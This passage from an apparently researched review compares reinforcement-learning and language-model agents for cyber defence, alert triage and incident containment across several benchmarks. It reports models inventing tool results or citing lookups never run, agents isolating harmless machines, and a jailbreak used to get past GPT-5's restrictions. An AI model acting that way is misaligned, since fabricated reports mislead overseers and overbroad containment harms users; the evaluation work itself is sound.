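The RL baseline may also be weaker than it needed to be. Doppalapudi and colleagues trained new policies for each network, which should have helped, but they didn't try to match the RL and LLM agents on training data or computing power. More training might have narrowed the gap on the largest network. The baseline figures also appear to come from a different set of runs than the LLM results. Twenty episodes of 100 steps make 2,000 steps, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.05%. The LLM results fit this, but baseline figures such as 5.32% and 14.88% don't.

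The best result, no successful disruption on the largest network, comes from 20 episodes. If the attacker's true success rate were 14%, it would still fail in all 20 about one time in 20. Twenty episodes are therefore too few to establish the very low failure rates that matter in rare cases.

The simulation contained few rare cases. The attacker never departed from its sequence, and the model read only text that code had generated from detector readings, so nobody could insert an instruction through a username. The model also had only three possible actions, which limited the mistakes it could make. The published measures don't count how often a defender isolated a harmless machine, although the simulator's scoring penalises doing so. A defender that isolated machines too readily could therefore score very well on these measures and still be unacceptable to the network's users.

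### The opposite result in CAGE Challenge 4

An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), found that trained policies did much better than language models. It used CAGE Challenge 4, a competition simulator in which five defending agents each guard part of a network. Simulated staff work on the same machines and occasionally fall for phishing. The defenders lose points when staff can't use a service or when the attacker damages one, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better.

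The RL team used KEEP, one of the best competition entries, which Castro and colleagues retrained so its agents could exchange short status messages. The LLM team used GPT-4o-mini, a small, fast model from 2024. Its prompt described a cybersecurity expert defending a network and left out the scoring rules to keep the task realistic. Each experiment ran for two episodes of 500 steps. The study used several attackers with different priorities.

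On average, the RL team scored −493 and the LLM team −2,547. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the LLM team did worse than no defence at all. Castro and colleagues partly blame the scoring, which measures availability and takes little account of an attacker who holds high privileges without breaking anything. That criticism is fair, since many real intruders steal data quietly, but it doesn't show that the LLM team would have beaten the RL team under a better scoring system.

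The LLM team was also about 104 times slower. Its runs averaged 4,705 seconds (one or two seconds per decision), compared with 45. This delay would matter in a simulator that trains a policy over millions of steps, but it matters less against an intruder who takes half an hour to reach a second machine.

Castro and colleagues also examined the reasons that a newer model, o3-mini, gave for its choices when it worked alongside four RL agents. It often placed decoys and avoided "Restore", which returns a machine to a clean state but takes it out of service for a while. This may be because the prompt warned about the disruption. The model sometimes attributed a message to the wrong agent or changed the meaning of an action. In an early version that didn't define "Remove", an LLM took it to mean disconnecting the machine, when it means deleting malicious processes. A playbook runs its commands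 without interpreting them, so this kind of error can't arise when it runs, but its author could still misunderstand a command when writing it.

### An audit of the score

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) give several reasons to distrust comparisons on this simulator. They reran KEEP and a second RL defender, H-MARL, and recorded what the simulator did at every step.

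Their main finding concerns actions that take more than one step, such as a Restore, which takes five, and placing a decoy, which takes two. If an agent issues another action before the first has finished, the simulator discards the new one without an error message. If the discarded action is a Restore, the team still loses a point, a penalty missing from the competition's published reward tables. Both RL defenders have code that checks whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in KEEP, its score fell from −187 to −287, almost entirely because of penalties for Restores that never ran.

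The LLM defenders had no such protection. They could see that an action was in progress, but their prompt gave them no option to wait. Castro and colleagues grouped 499 decisions from the o3-mini run by the reason given. In 101 of them, the reason concerned decoys still being set up, and the model responded by ordering an analysis. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator would have discarded every such order made while the agent was busy.

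This probably doesn't reverse the result, since the two teams were about 2,050 points apart. Under the standard attacker, switching off the busy check lowered KEEP's score by about 100 points and H-MARL's by 146. Discarded actions could lower scores more under a harsher attacker. When Rice and colleagues sent KEEP's agents a rapid burst of extra Restore orders, the team scored about 547 points worse than when the orders waited until an agent was free, a difference of about a quarter of the gap. The hidden penalty applies only to Restore, which the o3-mini agent avoided, though nobody has published the same breakdown for the GPT-4o-mini team. A rerun with a "wait" option would show whether the result holds.

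The audit has more effect on the claim by Castro and colleagues that the RL agent was passive. They based this on how much time it seemed to spend on an action called "Sleep", but KEEP has no such action. According to Rice and colleagues, the counts probably come from the simulator's log, which records "Sleep" whenever an agent is still busy with another action. If so, the agent was carrying out other actions during some of the time it appeared passive.

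Chance also makes the scores less precise than their decimal places imply. KEEP samples its actions from learned probabilities, and under the standard attacker this sampling accounts for 89% of the variation between episodes. The audit's figures imply that an average over two episodes would typically be off by about 45 points, which is small compared with a gap of 2,050 but larger than many differences between published defenders.

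The audit also found that KEEP's score fell from −187 to −552 when it always took its most probable action instead of sampling one. Doppalapudi and colleagues ran their trained executor the same way in Cyberwheel. This might have lowered the RL side's performance, but nobody has checked whether the effect is as large there. Rice and colleagues also do not establish whether Cyberwheel discards actions as CAGE 4 does.

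The RL defenders also did badly in some kinds of cases. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker that gained control of machines faster, returned to those it already held and spent more of its time disrupting services. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. Castro and colleagues had found that the choice of attacker made little difference to their RL team, but that finding held only for the attackers they tried.

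The two studies differ too much for either to refute the other. Castro and colleagues compared a small 2024 model, which was given no information about the scoring, with a leading competition entry. Doppalapudi and colleagues compared larger models, which had a simpler choice of actions, with policies they had trained themselves. Together, the studies suggest that the quality of the particular model and policy matters more than which type of decision core an organisation picks. Neither study included a playbook, which is what most organisations would be replacing.

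### Planning from a complete description

A symbolic planner is harder to match in one respect, because its plan is certain to work if its description of the situation is correct. For years, researchers found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested whether this was still true, and a revised version adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

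Corrêa and colleagues used tasks written in PDDL, a formal language for describing the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions. In a delivery problem, for example, the action "drive" requires the truck to be in a city with a road to another, and it moves the truck to that other city. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, 360 in all, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. Some of the tasks need more than 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools, and a separate program, VAL, checked every plan they produced. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per task.

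In a second round, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so "drive" might become "xqtv". This doesn't affect a symbolic planner, which doesn't use the meanings of words, but it removes clues that a language model might rely on.

| Tasks solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
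| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's result is impressive because Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 planning competition. The improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 also shows how quickly general conclusions about language models can go out of date. Tsegai and colleagues' triage results, for example, come from GPT-4.1.

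The results with disguised names are the most relevant to security, because an attacker can choose the names of files, accounts and programs, and an agent that relies on names is easier to mislead. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with meaningless names, while Gemini solved about 6% fewer. Memory may have helped Gemini, since its written reasoning often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. But it solved only seven fewer tasks in total across the four domains it never identified, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The experiment used meaningless names rather than deceptive ones, so it measures only part of the risk from names an attacker chooses.

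Gemini's total also hides its weakness in some domains. In Spanner, it solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but in Rovers it solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. An organisation whose problems resembled Rovers would be better off with the classical planner, regardless of the totals.

The planners still need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-card memory. The planners are also clearly better at finding the shortest possible plan, which this test didn't require.

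The main obstacle to using the result in a SOC is that every task came with a complete and correct description, and defenders rarely have one. The test shows that some models can now search for a long sequence of valid actions, but it didn't measure whether they can work out the state of a network from partial logs, which is most of what an investigation involves.

### Letting one component propose and another check

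Corrêa and colleagues discarded any plan that failed VAL's check. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this pairing of a language model with a checking program as a general design for planning, called LLM-Modulo. The model suggests a plan, external checkers test it for faults, and the model uses their feedback to try again until a plan passes. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) cites LLM-Modulo alongside other combined systems, such as LLM+P, which pairs a language model with a classical planner.

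The premise of Kambhampati's paper, stated in its title, is that LLMs "can't plan, but can help planning". Newer models have weakened the first half of that claim, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved. There is still a case for a checker however well a model plans, because the model can't guarantee that its plan is valid. A sound checker rejects a bad plan before it can cause damage, so only time is lost. This protection holds only if the checker's description of the network is correct.

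The AI Cyber Challenge applied language models and conventional program analysis to a different security task on a much larger scale. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes one of the competing systems, traces the contest back to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016. Systems in that earlier contest worked on simplified programs and relied on techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs until one makes it crash, and symbolic execution, which works out what input would lead the program to a given point. The newer contest added language models and used real software.

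*PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the contest used OSS-Fuzz, an existing fuzzing framework, and awarded points for both finding and patching bugs. This suits a division of labour in which conventional tools produce a crash and a model diagnoses it and writes a patch. *PatchIsland* coordinates several LLM agents for the repair stage. Software can then test the patch, without relying on the model's explanation, by running the crashing input again. If the program still crashes, the patch has failed.

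The rules also tested dependability. Teams could not touch their systems after installing them. The organisers sent each system new projects while it ran, and it had to stay within fixed budgets for computing and LLM use. A system that wrote good patches but stopped working halfway through would have lost points on every project that arrived afterwards.

The final ranking can't show how much the models contributed, because the systems differed in many ways at once. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic analysis of the competition, therefore also examines the finalists' source code, design documents and execution records. This evidence is still a weaker basis for comparing decision cores than an experiment like Cyberwheel, which changes one component and keeps the rest the same.

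The contest does show that propose-and-check works best when a program can test the result. A program can reproduce a crash, and rerunning the software shows whether a patch failed. In alert triage, code can check the facts an agent cites when it closes daryl's alert, but it can't run a test that proves nobody was attacking. Researchers can measure wrongly closed alerts only among those whose true cause they already know.

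## Alert triage experiments: which attacks get dismissed

To count wrongly closed alerts, researchers need a recorded attack, a list of the events the attacker caused, and an agent that can't see the list. Tsegai and colleagues built a test of this kind, ALERT-BENCH. They also logged every search the agents ran, so they could study how often a model dismissed a real attack and why.

### One recorded attack, five strategies

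ALERT-BENCH uses four days of logs from AIT-LDSv2, a public collection in which each attack event is labeled. Tsegai and colleagues replayed the logs in their original order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts as they would in a working SOC. They then selected 1,247 of these alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless, roughly keeping the original proportions.

All but five of the attack alerts came from the attacker looking for weaknesses in a web server. Guessing the names of hidden directories set off 126 alerts, and scanning WordPress for vulnerabilities set off 94. Of the other five, three came from a scan of network services and two from the attacker using the sudo command to gain higher privileges on a machine. Nearly all the harmless alerts were successful mail logins, generic intrusion-detection events or notices of new encrypted connections.

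Each agent started from one alert and could search the replayed logs. All five strategies below used GPT-4.1, which is now an older model. Some counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Strategy | How it investigates | Attacks missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 | 15 |
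| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 | 69 |

Even the best strategy, Direct-Prompt, missed 40.4% of attack alerts, and the worst, CoVe, missed 70.2%. Extra computation didn't help, since CoVe used about 33,000 tokens per alert and Direct-Prompt used about 5,000.

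A fixed rule would have beaten all of the agents. Two of Wazuh's detection rules, both for failed web requests, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Software that escalated only those alerts would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. This filter is easy to devise once the labels are known, and it wouldn't work on a website where broken links cause the same errors every day. But because nearly all the attack alerts came from those two rules, the recall figures mostly measure how an agent treats web scanning.

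All 225 alerts also come from one campaign. CoVe, the weakest strategy, still escalated 67 of them, so an analyst would have learned about the scanning, but might not have gone on to discover that the attacker had gained higher privileges.

### Empty searches as evidence of innocence

Agents dismissed attacks far more often when their searches returned nothing. ReAct dismissed 30.3% of attacks when at least one search found a record and 98.6% (69 of 70) when none did. The corresponding figures were 37.6% and 96.2% for Self-Refine, and 27.6% and 80.0% for Direct-Prompt.

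An empty result means only that one search found nothing. In a second scenario from the same collection, an agent investigated an alert about a request for a page on a web server. The attacker was guessing page names and requested this one only once. The agent searched for that name, found only the original alert, and closed the case. A search for other requests from the same visitor would probably have revealed the other guesses.

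This habit is hard to notice because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five strategies, dismissals after investigations that found nothing were right 937 times and wrong 211 times. Attacks made up 18% of the sample, but in a SOC where one alert in a thousand is an attack, the habit would look almost faultless. Escalating all of those alerts instead would have caught the 211 attacks but added 937 false alarms.

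Tsegai and colleagues found that ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when no search came back empty and 11.9% after two empty searches. This association doesn't prove that the empty results caused the dismissals, because an attack that leaves few traces may also be harder to recognise from the alert itself. One comparison supports a causal reading. On the 120 attacks for which both agents found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. They judged evidence about equally well once they had it, but ReAct more often finished with none. ReAct also searched more, which gave it more chances to get an empty result.

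Empty searches explain only some of the 602 misses, since 391 came from investigations that retrieved something. If ReAct had dismissed the 70 attacks with no records at the same rate as the others, it would still have missed about 68 attacks, or 30%.

### Verdicts with no lookup behind them

An agent can also report the result of a search it never ran. Elastic, which sells SIEM software, describes models that say a file is clean without calling VirusTotal, the malware-scanning service they were supposed to consult. In its tests, Elastic records every tool call and caps an answer's score at 6 out of 10 when necessary calls are missing. Its description of the method does not include failure rates, so the available figures come from fields other than security.

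*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) forced a model to call a tool that always returned something unusable, then checked whether the model reported the failure. The questions concerned fictional internal systems, such as the processor load on a particular server. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, answered 14.1% of 688 questions dishonestly. In those answers, it invented a value, presented a corrupted one as genuine, or cited a restriction that didn't exist.

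How often the model was dishonest depended mostly on how the tool failed. The rate was 0% when the tool returned an explicit error, 8.1% when it reported success but returned no data, and 45.3% when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. For a SOC, this suggests that a search that times out with an error is less dangerous than a log source that returns nothing useful without reporting an error.

Sethi and colleagues fixed most of this by adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. The rate of dishonest answers fell to 0.87%. Software can also read that statement and stop an agent from closing an alert based on a failed lookup.

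The software around the model can be partly at fault. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 mostly older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tasks. The models reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model. The main cause was a software flaw that engineers can correct. When a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response, the software accepted the answer without running the tool.

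Gurram also shows that scoring methods can easily hide the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program compared the wording of its answers with a reference text, but only 5.6% on the same 306 cases when a program checked the tool calls and the values they returned. A triage test that marks only the final verdict could likewise give full credit to an agent that guessed correctly.

### Reviews that broke correct verdicts

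Self-Refine and CoVe both review their initial verdicts before finishing. In ALERT-BENCH, these reviews introduced more errors than they corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine's review mainly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. CoVe's review also added false alarms, and it reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67.

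Before the review, each strategy had been right on about 90% of alerts, so reversing verdicts at random would have introduced about nine errors for every one it corrected. With both strategies, the review introduced about five errors for every one it corrected. That is better than random, but it still lowered accuracy, because a review only helps if more than half its changes are right.

Tsegai and colleagues attribute the problem to reviewing within the same context. The model rereads its own reasoning along with the evidence and usually adds nothing new. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model retrieved no further records during the review.

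The five strategies made roughly as many tool calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, but four of them had found less by the time they dismissed. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Some of this gap may arise because an ordinary login can have few related events to find. Still, none of the five strategies required a more complete investigation before dismissal.

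### Shared misses and the limits of voting

If different strategies miss different attacks, an organisation could run several and combine their verdicts. How well this works depends on how independent the misses are.

If the strategies missed attacks independently, the chance that all five miss the same attack would be the product of their miss rates, and all five would miss about 9 of the 225 attacks. Giving each strategy the average miss rate (602 misses in 1,125 investigations, or 53.5%) yields the highest expected count for that total, which is still only about 10. All five actually missed 26 attacks. They also agreed more than expected on the easy attacks, with all five catching 32, compared with about 4 expected under independence.

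Some attacks were therefore hard for every strategy. Twenty of the 26 came from the WordPress scan. Ambiguous labels explain little of the difficulty, since only two of the 26 had a log entry that was otherwise identical to a harmless one.

A majority vote would be a poor way to combine these strategies even if their misses were independent. Five independent investigators that each miss 53.5% of attacks would miss about 57% by majority vote, because voting raises a miss rate that is already above half. Self-Consistency, which took the majority verdict of three ReAct-style investigations per alert, missed 122 attacks, while a single ReAct investigation per alert missed 116.

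A better rule is to escalate an alert when any of the five strategies escalates it. This would have missed only the 26 attacks that all five strategies missed, for a recall of 88.4%. Analysts would have received 27% of the queue, including 143 harmless alerts, and all five investigations would have had to run for every alert.

### AIDA: a verdict, a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a sixth agent, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to correct the habits they had observed. In AIDA, the model plays three separate roles, Strategist, Adversary and Judge, and ordinary code runs the searches.

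One harmless alert shows how the roles interact. It concerned a mail login by the user rebecca.blake, whose account had seven successful logins from one internal address within three minutes. The Strategist investigated and, required to give a verdict and cite its evidence, chose "attack" with a confidence of 0.95 because the logins seemed too close together for a person. The Adversary saw the verdict and the search results but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It objected that no login had failed, that none came from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge read both sides and correctly closed the alert.

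The Judge has a stricter standard for dismissing alerts than the simpler strategies. It can close an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it. An empty search isn't enough by itself. If something important is missing, the Judge can order another round of searches, up to three in total. The code that runs the searches trims each result to the relevant fields and adds it to a shared record.

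On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless alerts. It caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all the other strategies had missed. Analysts would receive 18.4% of alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the simpler strategies, but very little of that work would be wasted because 18.0% of the alerts were attacks. AIDA made about twice as many tool calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, roughly seven times as much as with Direct-Prompt.

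AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts. It missed three of the 220 from web scanning, all three from the service scan, and one of the two from privilege escalation. The last two categories contain only five alerts, which is far too few to estimate a rate, so the reported 97% recall almost entirely reflects web scanning.

AIDA may also fit this test too closely, because it was designed to address failures on the same alerts used to evaluate it. The Strategist's instructions include a warning that a scan may leave no evidence beyond the alert itself, and that the absence of other events doesn't make it harmless. This is sensible advice in general, but it also suits nearly every attack in the sample. However, Tsegai and colleagues tuned the prompts on 170 separate alerts and froze them before the final test.

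On the second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of about 20 attacks and raised two false alarms among 337 alerts. The result is encouraging, but the scenario comes from the same collection as the first, and there are no published results on it for the simpler strategies.

### Which part of AIDA did the work

Tsegai and colleagues removed each role in turn to find out what it contributed, using a subset of 300 alerts that included 54 attacks. The counts here are calculated from the published precision and recall.

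| Roles used | Attacks missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed 7% of attacks and used only slightly more tokens than Direct-Prompt, which missed 40% on the full sample. Most of the improvement in recall therefore came before any challenge or judgement. The Strategist's instructions, larger search budget or tidier record of evidence could explain it, but the experiment doesn't separate these.

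The debate mostly removed false alarms. In the full test, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them escalations of harmless alerts, so it never overturned the dismissal of an attack. With GPT-4.1, the Judge also never used its safeguard of ordering a second round of searches. *CORTEX* (2025), which also divides triage among specialised agents, likewise reports fewer false alarms than single agents produce.

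An organisation mainly concerned about missed attacks might prefer to leave out the Adversary, since the Strategist and Judge alone missed two fewer attacks at less than half the cost, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

AIDA's performance also depended on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that organisations can run themselves, matched GPT-4.1, with four missed attacks and one false alarm. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attacks but escalated 31 harmless alerts. GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attacks, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. Extra rounds corrected seven of GPT-OSS's verdicts without making any correct ones wrong, but for Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 and made 33 correct ones wrong.

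Qwen and GPT-4.1 disagreed on only two of the 300 alerts, so at least three of the four attacks each one missed were the same. Adding Qwen to GPT-4.1 to form a council of different models, the kind e2e-assure recommends, would therefore have caught at most one more attack. Both models had the same instructions and tools, and models with different ones might have fewer misses in common.

### SIR-Bench: high detection, many false alarms

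An agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS) did much better than the five simple strategies. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 794 cases, 475 of them attacks. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, averaged over ten runs.

The cases began as 129 patterns from AWS incident records, with customer information removed. For each pattern, software built a small cloud environment and carried out the attack, or a harmless activity that resembled one. An LLM then produced variations with different names, regions and techniques. Security engineers checked these and rejected about 15%. The evidence in the test is realistic, but 794 variations on 129 patterns provide less independent information than 794 separate incidents would.

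The results differ considerably by type of case:

| Type of case | Attacks detected | False alarms rejected | Number of false-alarm cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.3% | 61.0% | 59 |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 112 |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 75 |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 73 |

The last two columns don't agree with the overall figure. Weighting each rejection rate by its number of cases gives about 219 correct rejections out of 319, or 69%, but the overall rate of 73.4% implies 234. The same calculation for attacks reproduces the published 97.1%, so the discrepancy affects only the false alarms. If the figures by type come from one run and the overall figure from ten, chance might explain some of the gap, but Begimher and colleagues don't say so.

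SIR-Bench counts the new facts the agent uncovers, to distinguish an investigation from a rewording of the alert. The published totals for this measure are also impossible, because they show at least five new facts in 68.4% of attack cases but at least three in only 64.6%, and every case with five also has three. Weighting the figure for each attack type by its number of attacks gives about 45% for five or more facts, so the depth of these investigations is less certain than their detection rate.

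Malicious file execution is the most informative attack type. The SIR-Bench agent relied on CloudTrail, which records the commands people and programs send to an AWS account but not what happens inside a machine, so it lacked much of the relevant evidence. It still escalated 96.3% of these attacks, but it also escalated more than half of the false alarms. In ALERT-BENCH, by contrast, the simple strategies usually dismissed alerts when evidence was lacking. An agent that lacks evidence may therefore err in either direction, and the SIR-Bench agent tended to escalate too much, which is the safer error.

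Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with human analysts, who they say typically detect 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. But the human figures come from operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases. The agent's makers also built the test, and they don't name the model the agent used.

### SIABench: strong scores on supplied evidence

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, which includes 135 triage cases. The researchers, from Concordia University and Defence Research and Development Canada, tested models they hadn't made. Each case consists of one alert and a packet capture, which is a recording of about 10,000 packets of network traffic. The model can run analysis tools on the capture before deciding whether the alert is real.

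On the first set of 100 alerts, half of them attacks, GPT-5 caught 48 attacks and dismissed every harmless alert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 attacks but escalated four harmless alerts. The smaller and older GPT-4o-mini missed seven attacks and escalated 18 harmless alerts.

The second set has 30 harmless alerts but only five attacks. Each of the four tested models caught four of the attacks, so their 80% recall is little help in comparing them. They differed more on the harmless alerts, where GPT-5 dismissed all 30 and GPT-4o-mini only 14. GPT-5's built-in policies blocked some of the tasks in SIABench, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. A SOC that uses GPT-5 without a jailbreak may get fewer answers.

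Another part of SIABench tests full investigations of 25 real attack scenarios from analyst training platforms, with 229 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions per scenario, but got every question right in only eight scenarios. It correctly answered all the questions about reconnaissance, such as who had scanned the network, and 74% of those about techniques attackers use to avoid detection, such as disguised code. Errors also carried forward, so a model that failed to extract a malicious document from the traffic then got the questions about that document wrong.

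### Why the results differ

| Test and agent | Attacks / harmless | Source of evidence | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, simple strategies with GPT-4.1 | 225 / 1,022 | Agent searches a SIEM | 40.4–70.2% | 0.1–6.8% |
| ALERT-BENCH, AIDA with GPT-4.1 | 225 / 1,022 | Agent searches a SIEM | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| SIR-Bench, AWS agent | 475 / 319 | Agent searches cloud records | 2.9% | 27% or about 31% |
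| SIABench, GPT-5 | 55 / 80 | Test supplies a packet capture | 5.5% | 0% |

Newer models probably account for some of the difference. On SIABench's first set, accuracy ranged from 75% for GPT-4o-mini to 98% for GPT-5 with the same agent and alerts. But AIDA shows that an older model can also miss very few attacks in a well-designed agent. Tsegai and colleagues didn't rerun the simple strategies with a newer model, so it is unclear how much a better model alone would reduce the 40% miss rate.

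Having to find the evidence matters too. SIABench gives the model the capture, so the model can't search the wrong machine or choose the wrong hour, as a real triage agent can. The SIR-Bench agent did have to search and still detected nearly every attack, so searching doesn't always lead to misses. But besides scanning, the attackers in SIR-Bench assumed new roles, opened storage and copied data, and each action left another record to find, whereas many ALERT-BENCH alerts concerned a single failed web request.

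The share of attacks also differs, from 60% of cases in SIR-Bench to 41% in SIABench and 18% in ALERT-BENCH. *CORTEX* cites research in which false-positive rates approach 99% and industry reports that put them at 40% to 45%, so there is no single realistic proportion. Adding more harmless alerts wouldn't change recall, but how hard they are to dismiss does affect the false-alarm rate. SIR-Bench's harmless alerts were designed to look suspicious, whereas 433 of those in ALERT-BENCH were successful mail logins. Rejecting about 70% of SIR-Bench's harmless alerts may be harder than rejecting 99% of ALERT-BENCH's.

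Finally, the people who ran a test often had a stake in the result. AWS tested its own agent, and Tsegai and colleagues built both AIDA and the benchmark on which it won. But they also published AIDA's prompts, its misses by attack type, and the tests with roles removed, which show that the Strategist alone accounts for most of the gain. The SIR-Bench team plans to release its cases and labels so others can repeat the test.

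These experiments provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to the agent. ALERT-BENCH and SIABench replay traffic that nobody created with a language model in mind, and Begimher and colleagues list resistance to prompt injection as future work. ALERT-BENCH also contains few severe late-stage attacks, and its only evidence on privilege escalation comes from two alerts.

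## Stress tests: misleading evidence, broken tools and repeated runs

The agents in the triage experiments could only give verdicts, so a mistake did no immediate damage. Other experiments let agents act or stress-tested them. A stress test deliberately makes conditions harder, for example by planting false evidence or breaking a tool, and records how the agent responds. Repeating the same case is also useful, because an agent may get it right only some of the time.

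### Agents that can isolate machines

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests whether language models contain the right targets while an attack is under way. Each simulated incident begins with a phishing email. The attacker then uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, accesses data and tries to copy it out. A language model plays the attacker within fixed rules, and the attack continues while the defending agent investigates.

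The agent has 15 steps in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset an account. Some of the text it reads was planted to mislead it. A program compares the agent's actions with an answer key and ignores the claims in the agent's report.

Barnes first tested four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2) on 40 incidents each, then added four more in a post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). The results below for all eight models come from that post, with episode counts calculated from the published percentages.

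| Model | Episodes with any containment (of 40) | Episodes with a wrong containment (of 40) | Wrong actions per correct action | Evidence-gated action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 0.39 | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 0.79 | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 0.42 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 0.44 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 0.44 | 39.2% |
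| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 0.45 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 0.21 | 35.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 0.69 | 26.7% |

The original four models took a wrong containment action in between 45% and 82.5% of episodes. Barnes reports that every model identified the real threat when it acted. The mistakes were actions against additional targets, such as blocking a harmless domain along with the attacker's.

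These rates are per episode, so an episode counts even if only one of its actions was wrong. GPT-5.2 Codex made a mistake in 60% of its episodes, but only roughly 17% of its containment actions were wrong, compared with about 44% for Opus 4.6. Both measures matter to a SOC, since wrongly isolating a single payment server can cause an outage even if every other action was right.

A model can also have a low rate of wrong containments because it often takes no action. Sonnet 4.5 made a wrong containment in only 45% of its 40 episodes, but it contained nothing in 15 of them, and the attacker reached the final stage in all 15. When it contained something, it hit a wrong target in 18 of 25 episodes (72%). GPT-5.2 Codex did better on this measure, at 62%.

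Barnes calls this restraint in acting "calibration", a word that usually means that confidence matches accuracy. One measure of it is the evidence-gated action rate, the share of containment actions that the agent took after retrieving trusted evidence about the target. An agent gets no credit for isolating a machine, even a compromised one, if it didn't first find a trusted record that mentions the machine.

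Sonnet 4.6 had the highest evidence-gated rate of the eight models, yet it acted against a wrong target in 37 of 40 episodes. A log entry can mention a machine without showing that anything is wrong with it, so an agent can check the logs before acting and still misjudge them. Waiting longer didn't reliably help either. Sonnet 4.6 took its first containment action at step 9.8 on average, compared with step 4.3 for GPT-5.2 Codex, which made mistakes in far fewer episodes.

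The wrong targets followed a pattern. GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the second machine the attacker moves to, and blocked harmless billing and HR domains. All eight models also opened with the same three steps in every incident. Barnes suspects that the models were following habits from training, such as isolating the machine an attacker would probably want next, instead of reasoning from the evidence.

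### How far to trust the OpenSec figures

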